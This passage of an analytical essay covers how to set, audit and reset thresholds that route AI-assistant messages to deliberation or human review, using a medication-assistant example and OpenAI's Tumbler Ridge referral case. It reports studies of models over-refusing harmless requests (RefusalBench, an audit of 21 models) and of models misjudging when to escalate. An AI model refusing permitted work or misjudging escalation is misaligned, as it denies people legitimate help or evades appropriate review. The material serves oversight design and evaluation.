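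Net benefit also reveals bad calibration. If the scoring trigger reported probabilities ten times too low, its area under the ROC curve would still be 0.92. But at a threshold of 0.5 percent it would flag only messages with a true probability above 5 percent, and its net benefit would fall from 399 to 156. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes two real models for predicting prostate cancer. One has an area of 0.67 and some miscalibration, and the other has an area of 0.61. A doctor cannot tell from those figures alone which model to use.

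The tester has to take the base rate from ordinary traffic, because target cases make up half of the constructed test set. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, adapt decision curves to medical studies with the same design.

Vickers and colleagues argue that the option with the highest expected benefit is the right choice even if its advantage is not statistically significant. For example, someone hurrying home should take a bus that has averaged 30 minutes rather than one that has averaged 35, even if the averages cover only a few trips. This is sound advice when the choice cannot wait, but testers usually have time to collect more data before release. If they have measured the phrase rule's sensitivity on 50 cases, they should test more before choosing.

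### The trouble with accuracy and the area under the curve

Many researchers report measures that ignore the cost ratio. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to examine 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for classifiers at two of them, and the area under the ROC curve was the most common at the third, a health conference.

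Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight. A trigger that never flagged anything would classify 99.9 percent of the medication assistant's messages correctly, while the trigger with the best threshold classifies only 96.4 percent correctly.

The area under the curve has a subtler defect. Flores and colleagues, building on earlier work by the statistician David Hand, show that it amounts to averaging the loss over different weightings of missed cases against false alarms, and that these weightings come from the model's own scores. The scores therefore determine how much a missed case counts, although nobody trained the model to judge that. They accept the measure when the task is to pick a fixed number of cases, as when reviewers have time for exactly 10,000 messages.

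They recommend averaging the loss over the range of thresholds that people consider reasonable. The *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, averages over all thresholds from 0 to 100 percent. The panel's thresholds run from 0.07 to 0.5 percent, so more than 99 percent of that range is irrelevant to the medication assistant. The bounded version covers only thresholds between a and b, and the average loss is proportional to:

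[mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] ÷ (b − a)

Here s is the predicted probability, y is 1 for a target case and 0 otherwise, and "clip" moves a value outside the range to its nearest end. A message with a predicted probability of 3 percent therefore counts the same as one with 60 percent, which is right because every panel member would want deliberation on both.

A single average makes it easy to rank many triggers, but a decision curve lets each panel member see the result at their own cost ratio. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a review of 32 measures, recommends reporting the area under the curve, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for each outcome, and net benefit. Reporting the same set seems best for triggers too, since the area describes how well the scores rank cases and net benefit describes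 what the designer gains by acting on them. The review also warns that accuracy and F1 can mislead at most thresholds that matter in medicine.

### Overcaution and missed harm in current models

Published tests of language models measure both kinds of error, but only in the models' answers. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits 21 models and finds almost no correlation between how often they refuse harmless requests and how often they comply with harmful ones (r = −0.03). If the models had the same d′ and differed only in their thresholds, those that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones. The result suggests that the models also differ in how well they tell the two kinds of request apart. Llama-3-8B, one of the more cautious models, complied with 0.30 percent of harmful requests and refused 11.12 percent of harmless ones, which corresponds to a d′ of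 about 4.

Other results depend heavily on the model and the subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that models given identical prompts about biological research refused between 0.6 and 94.9 percent of them. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9 percent of these harmless prompts but only 51.9 percent of borderline ones, the opposite of what a sensible threshold would produce. The results also depend on how refusal is defined. Across all models, 47.3 percent of responses were refusals when partial answers counted as refusals, and 31.5 percent when they did not.

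Tests like *XSTest* and OpenAI's grade only final answers, so they don't show whether the trigger fired. A system could deliberate about every message, clear all the harmless ones and get a perfect score on overcaution, even though much of that deliberation was unnecessary. It could also get a dangerous request right because its fast process refused without deliberating, in which case the trigger played no part. To measure the trigger, a tester has to record each message's score, whether it was flagged, and what both the fast process and deliberation would have answered.

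### Tests of the decision to escalate

A few studies measure something closer to the trigger. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured when language models hand a decision to a person. Eight models made predictions in tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate it. Before each prediction, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. They varied that accuracy to find the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

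If a wrong decision is R times as bad as an escalation, a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R. This threshold is 75 percent when R is 4 and 99.5 percent when R is 200, as it is for the medication assistant. The models' implicit thresholds ranged from 53 percent for GPT-5-mini to more than 100 percent for two others. Values above 100 percent are possible because the thresholds come from fitting a straight line to the results. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91 percent. A developer who replaced one model with another could therefore unintentionally change how often the system deliberates.

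Without the hint, the models were also overconfident about their own accuracy in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Telling the small model Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer was four times as bad as an escalation raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0 to 63.9 percent. Combined with extended reasoning, the same instruction raised it to 78.8 percent. Relying on extended reasoning is awkward for a trigger, which is meant to avoid using it on every case.

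Training worked better. After DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained the model on worked examples of the cost calculation, it made almost no wrong choices, even on a task it had not seen. But when they removed the hint about accuracy, the share of correct choices fell to about 84 percent because the model made up an accuracy figure. The medication assistant would have the same problem, because a son's message doesn't include the probability that his mother has refused.

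The study asked each model directly whether to escalate, and most of its tasks had no moral content. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues used moral cases, but they told the models to look for moral features. No published study seems to have measured the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of a trigger for moral cases in general. A designer can borrow the method of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju by writing messages that make a refusal gradually more likely and recording when the trigger starts to fire.

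## Checking and resetting the threshold in operation

Once the trigger is in use, only flagged cases get a verdict from deliberation, which can make the trigger's sensitivity look much higher than it is. In the running example, the trigger catches 577 of the 1,000 target cases in a million messages, a sensitivity of 57.7 percent. If complaints reveal 23 of the 423 it missed, the records contain only 600 target cases, and the sensitivity calculated from them is 96 percent (577 of 600).

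Medical statisticians call this *verification bias*. Doctors often reserve a definitive but unpleasant test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose first test was positive. A study that includes only patients with a definitive result then makes the first test look more sensitive than it is. In 1983, Begg and Greenes published a correction in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. They took the share of ill patients among the verified ones with each test result and applied it to everyone with that result. For a trigger, this gives:

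sensitivity = flagged target cases ÷ (flagged target cases + unflagged cases × share of target cases among audited unflagged cases)

The correction assumes that verification depends only on the trigger's result and other recorded features of the case. Complaints violate this assumption because people complain when something has gone wrong. A designer who treated the conversations people complain about as typical of all unflagged conversations would greatly overestimate the number of missed cases, so the audited cases have to come from a random sample.

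### Auditing the cases that passed

About 964,000 of every million messages to the medication assistant pass without deliberation. A random audit of 5,000 of them would find about two missed cases. If it found exactly two, the formula would give a sensitivity of 60 percent, close to the true value, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 29 to 93 percent. About one in nine such audits would find no missed cases.

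Small labelling errors can also produce more false misses than real ones. An auditor who wrongly marked 1 in 1,000 harmless messages as target cases would add five false misses to the two real ones. The panel should therefore check every apparent miss before anyone counts it.

The audit works better if it samples more heavily just below the threshold, where missed cases are most common. The next table divides 5,000 audited messages among three score ranges.

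| Score | Unflagged messages | Missed cases among them | Messages audited | Average number found | Missed cases that each find represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.81 | 123,400 | 264 | 1,800 | 3.9 | 69 |
| 0 to 1 | 341,100 | 136 | 2,100 | 0.8 | 162 |
| Below 0 | 499,500 | 23 | 1,100 | 0.05 | 454 |

The last column corrects for the uneven sampling. If the auditors find four missed cases in the top range and one in the middle, they estimate a total of 4 × 69 + 162, or 438. This audit finds nearly five missed cases on average instead of two, and its estimate is about as precise as one from a random audit of 8,000 messages. The gain is modest because the lower ranges contain so many messages that a single missed case found in the bottom range would double the estimate.

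Sampling messages near the threshold is a better way to check whether it is in the right place. If the trigger is well calibrated, about 1 in 250 messages with scores between 1.6 and 1.81 is a target case, so a sample of 2,000 such messages should contain about eight. If auditors found 20, the true probability in that range would be about 1 percent, twice the level at which deliberation becomes worthwhile. The designer should then lower the threshold, even without knowing the total number of missed cases.

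Neither use of the score helps with cases that the score gets badly wrong. Suppose another 200 sons per million messages ask only whether the tablets can be taken with yoghurt, although their mothers have refused the tablets, and these messages score like ordinary ones. About 170 of them would score below 1, so an audit confined to the top range would miss them. Auditors who did read them would not learn of the refusal, because the sons left it out. To find such cases, the assistant must deliberate on a random sample of unflagged conversations while they are happening and ask the sons why their mothers aren't taking the tablets. At the earlier price of $1 per needless deliberation, a sample of 5,000 conversations would cost about $5,000, or 6 percent of the trigger's net benefit per million messages.

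These random deliberations also provide better training data. If a developer retrains the trigger only on cases it flagged, the data includes none of the cases it missed, so each new version can miss the same kinds of cases.

### Running a trigger silently

A log of reviewed flags is enough to test a stricter threshold, because reviewers have already judged every case that the stricter threshold would drop. The auditors of the mental-health app Ash used their log this way. The log doesn't include the cases that a looser threshold would add, so it is not enough to test one.

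The designer can test a looser threshold or a new trigger by running it silently on live messages. The system records which messages the new setting would flag, but these flags don't affect the assistant's answers. Reviewers then examine a sample of the messages that only one of the two settings, old or new, flags. Unlike a constructed test set, live messages have real wording and the real base rate, and the designer also learns how many reviewers the new setting would need.

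Results from silent running may not hold once the trigger acts, because people may change their behavior. For example, a son who finds that the word "refuses" brings questions can leave it out next time. Reviewers with plenty of time to read a sample may also be more careful than reviewers with a full queue. Both triggers can miss the same case, so the designer still needs a random audit.

The new trigger should run alongside the current one so that nobody loses protection during the test. A reviewer who finds an urgent case should be free to act on it, as long as the record notes that the test affected what happened.

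### Planting known cases

Airports test their baggage screeners with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software shows a message that it was artificial. If the screener lets it pass, the message says that they missed it. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could not measure a screener's hit rate without artificial ones.

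The designer of the medication assistant could plant test messages before the trigger to measure its sensitivity, or in the reviewers' queue to measure how many flags they heed. Suppose 360 planted messages are added to the 36,000 flags from a million messages, and reviewers catch 288 of the planted ones. Their catch rate is then 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Anthropic planted the dangerous command in its coding study in a similar way.

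The result applies to real cases only if planted cases are equally hard to spot. Writers tend to make refusals too explicit, and reviewers may recognize planted messages by their style. Planting also changes what it measures, because it raises the share of target cases in the queue from 1.6 to 2.6 percent and may keep reviewers more alert. If the designer stops planting cases, the measured rate may no longer hold. Planted cases cannot reveal a kind of harm that nobody has thought to write about.

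### Estimating the unseen total from two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for target cases if the assistant has two detectors:

estimated total = (cases found by the trigger × cases found by the other detector) ÷ cases found by both

Suppose the phrase rule from the previous section runs alongside the trigger and finds 450 target cases. If the two detectors succeed independently, about 260 cases will appear on both lists, and the formula gives 577 × 450 ÷ 260, or about 1,000.

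The two detectors are probably not independent, since both respond to plain statements of refusal. If 400 cases appeared on both lists, the formula would give a total of 649. The detectors would have found 627 cases between them, so the designer would conclude that 22 remained unseen, when the true number would be 373.

The method also assumes that both detectors cover the same messages, that reviewers have verified everything on both lists, and that every target case has some chance of being found. When the detectors tend to find and miss the same cases, the estimate is best treated as a minimum. A source that does not depend on the son's wording, such as reports from pharmacists or home-care nurses, would make a better second detector than another text filter.

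### Changes in the messages and in the system

A threshold that was right at launch can become wrong even if nobody changes it. New wording may lower the scores of target cases, as in the earlier example of a popular video about yoghurt. An update to the fast process can also change which cases are target cases, because the definition depends on what the fast process would answer. If an update corrected half of the medication assistant's errors, the base rate would halve and the best threshold would rise from 1.81 to 2.15, even if the messages stayed the same.

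Many operators watch the share of messages flagged, which is a poor guide to the number of missed cases when target cases are rare. If target cases became ten times as common, the share flagged would rise only from 3.6 to 4.1 percent, while missed cases would rise from 423 to about 4,230 per million messages.

Counting confirmed hits is better, but a fall in the count can have more than one cause. Suppose hits fall from 577 to 210 per million messages. Target cases may have become rarer, falling from 1,000 to 364 per million, so that the trigger now misses 154. Or sons may have begun to write more guardedly, lowering the average score of target cases from 2 to 1, so that the trigger now misses 790. The flags would look almost the same in both cases. An audit of 5,000 unflagged messages would find about four missed cases if the wording had changed and about one if target cases had become rarer,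 so the designer would probably need several audits to tell which had happened.

### When reviewers' judgments drift

Reviewers' standards can change too. In one experiment in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (Levari et al., 2018), people played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow proposed studies. Those who saw fewer clearly unethical proposals as the session went on began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had earlier allowed. In companion experiments, people judged whether dots were blue or purple, and as blue dots became rare, they called more of the purplish ones blue. Neither warning them in advance nor paying them to stay consistent prevented this.

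Rarity had the opposite effect in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), in which people searched cluttered pictures of overlapping objects for a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues reported that newly trained airport screeners also missed more when targets were rare.

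The contrast may arise because the ethics board could see each proposal plainly and had to decide whether it was bad enough, while the searchers had to decide when to stop looking. A reviewer of the assistant's flags has to make both kinds of decision. As refusals become rarer, the reviewer might treat "she pulls a face" as a refusal but overlook an explicit one deep in a long conversation. The number of reported target cases could then stay steady even if the cases themselves were completely different.

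To check whether reviewers are still applying the same standard, the designer can mix the same hundred old cases into the queue every few months, without identifying them, and compare the verdicts. If reviewers used to mark 30 as target cases and now mark 40, their standard has changed. Planted cases could also serve as practice that helps reviewers overlook fewer targets. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep a better standard when targets became rare again.

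### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Police say that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school. She was found dead at the school. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the earlier events. In June 2025, an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it had found no "credible and imminent planning". The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that the threshold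 for a referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

According to this version of events, the automated trigger and the threshold for a ban therefore both worked, but the case did not meet the threshold for telling the police. A more sensitive automated trigger would have made no difference in June 2025, because human reviewers already had the case.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the matter and some urged managers to contact the police. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports 30 complaints from people present at the shooting. The complaints allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended a referral and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations,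 overruled it. OpenAI denies that the head of global affairs took part in the decision or that public relations influenced it. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued in California, alleging that OpenAI failed to warn the police.

Each account suggests a different remedy. If the threshold was too high, OpenAI needed new criteria. If reviewers misapplied a reasonable threshold, they needed training and a second opinion. If managers overruled a sound recommendation, the company needed to change who decides. Outsiders had little basis for choosing between these explanations, because OpenAI had not released the conversations when BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* reported on the letter.

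OpenAI's separate system for detecting banned users who open new accounts missed the shooter's second account, which the company learned of only after police had released her name. The ban may have made her harder to monitor, because her later conversations were no longer connected to the record that had worried the reviewers. Designers should consider this risk whenever crossing one threshold triggers an action that hides evidence needed to apply the next one.

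It is also unclear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The Independent reports that police had past contacts with the shooter over mental health, so officers might have taken a warning more seriously or might have had no grounds to do more.

### How OpenAI changed the bar

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral criteria "several months ago" with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. The new criteria allow for users who do not discuss the target, means and timing of planned violence but may still pose an imminent risk. A rule that required all three details would miss many people who were planning an attack. If they mentioned each detail half the time, independently of the others, the rule would catch only one in eight.

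O'Leary added that OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria. That is some evidence that the change was in the right direction, but a rule that catches one known case may still miss many others or produce many false alarms. OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*).

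"Several months" before the letter was probably before the shooting. OpenAI already had the June account in its records, so applying the new criteria to old cases could have led to a referral in time. O'Leary's letter mentions no such check. In March, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message flagged in the past year, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him reassessments were under way (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). OpenAI does not seem to have published the results.

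OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process after the change. Automated systems flag conversations or accounts, and trained staff then read them in context and can dismiss them, ban the user or escalate the case. A smaller group of cases gets a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The evidence needed to meet the bar has changed but its wording hardly has, so a tester who compared only the two published phrases would miss the change.

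### Referrals and false alarms since the change

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new criteria increased referrals. The company also did not report how many cases led to arrests or charges, or how many conversations the referrals came from.

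OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, the authorities held him for 54 days and then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. An arrest is therefore not enough to classify a referral as a hit. A successful intervention is also hard to verify, because it may never become clear whether the person would have carried out the attack.

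False alarms can do serious harm. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) gives OpenAI's example of police arriving unannounced at a young person's door and distressing the family. OpenAI has published no estimate of how often its referrals are unfounded.

The first edition of a twice-yearly Community Safety Report is due in early 2027, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *ChatGPT teen safety*. OpenAI has promised relevant data and anonymized examples, but according to Rijo its announcement does not list the measures it will publish. The most useful figures would be the number of cases at each stage, the outcomes of referrals, and the results of a random audit of cases that reviewers decided not to refer.

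OpenAI has since added responses short of calling the police. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. Ending a novelist's chat by mistake does much less harm than sending officers to her home, so the threshold for ending a chat can reasonably be lower. But a dangerous user may move to another account or service, as the shooter did after her ban.

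### Resetting a threshold after one terrible miss

At the medication assistant's best setting, the trigger misses 423 target cases per million messages, so finding one of them is no evidence that the setting is wrong, even though people naturally want a lower threshold after a disaster. The designer should ask what the case shows that wasn't already known. It calls for a new threshold only if it shows that the harm is greater than anyone had estimated, not if it shows that the score cannot detect a certain type of message or that reviewers failed to act on a flag.

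Suppose the assistant has answered 100 million messages and missed about 42,300 target cases when an investigation links one of those missed cases to a death. At the earlier values of $10 million for a death and $1 for a deliberation, the death adds about 236 to the average harm of a missed case. If the original estimate of 250 did not include deaths, the average harm rises to 486 and the best threshold score falls from 1.81 to about 1.47. If the estimate already included deaths at about this rate, the threshold should stay where it is.

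One death is also weak evidence about the rate of deaths. The 95 percent confidence interval for the added harm runs from about 6 to 1,300, and the corresponding thresholds run from 1.79 to 0.89. The estimate is probably also too high, because nobody would have made it if there had been no death. A designer who reacted to the death by overestimating the harm tenfold would turn the trigger's net benefit into a loss, as calculated earlier.

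Per million messages, lowering the threshold from 1.81 to 1.47 would catch about 124 more target cases and raise about 34,900 more false alarms, nearly doubling the reviewers' work. If the share of flags that reviewers heed then fell from half to less than 41 percent, they would act on fewer target cases than before.

Publicity makes such overreactions more likely because a missed case can become national news, while an unnecessary police visit usually stays private. If every notorious miss lowers the threshold and nothing raises it, false alarms will multiply until reviewers stop reading them or managers switch the system off. One safeguard is to require anyone who proposes a change after a miss to present a random sample of recent false alarms along with the missed case. The designer should also decide in advance what evidence would justify raising or lowering the threshold.

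OpenAI may still have been right to relax its criteria. Its earlier rule required signs of imminent violence, which an account flagged eight months before an attack will often lack. This weakness follows from the rule itself, so recognizing it does not take a large sample, but deciding how far to relax the rule requires data on false alarms.

The company need not make the decision alone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. A common rule would make it easier to hold companies to account, but if it relied on a phrase such as "credible risk", each company's reviewers would still set their own standard. Shared example cases with agreed verdicts would reduce that variation.

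### What a record of the change should contain

A good record lets someone who was not involved in the decision understand why the threshold changed and check later whether the change worked. The next table compares the invented death above with what is publicly known about OpenAI's referral criteria.

| Entry | Medication assistant | OpenAI's referral criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new rule | Flag scores above 1.81; now above 1.47 | General description only |
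| Date of the change | Exact day and software version | "Several months" before 26 February 2026 |
| Who decided | Named panel members, with any dissent | Outside experts advised; decision-makers not named |
| Reason | Average harm revised from 250 to 486 after one death | A user may not mention target, means and timing |
| Predicted effect | 124 more hits and 34,900 more false alarms per million messages | Not published |
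| Old cases rechecked | Last month's messages with scores from 1.47 to 1.81 | Reportedly under way in March 2026; no published result |
| Next review | In three months, or at once if reviewers fall behind | Periodic checks of automated thresholds promised, without dates |

The record can be tested against its prediction that hits should rise from 577 to about 701 per million messages. If hits stay near 577 while the flags double, either the extra flags contain fewer target cases than expected or reviewers are no longer finding them. Planted cases would help distinguish between these two explanations.

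Rechecking old cases is urgent when the harm may be continuing. Each million past messages contains about 124 target cases with scores between 1.47 and 1.81, and in some of them a son may still be hiding tablets in his mother's food.

Someone outside the developer should also be able to inspect the record. Bond quotes Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, who objects that the only people examining these safety systems are those who make money from them. Osman reports that Solomon asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess OpenAI's new protocols. Such experts would need to see a random sample of the cases that fell just short of the threshold to judge it as well as the written procedure.
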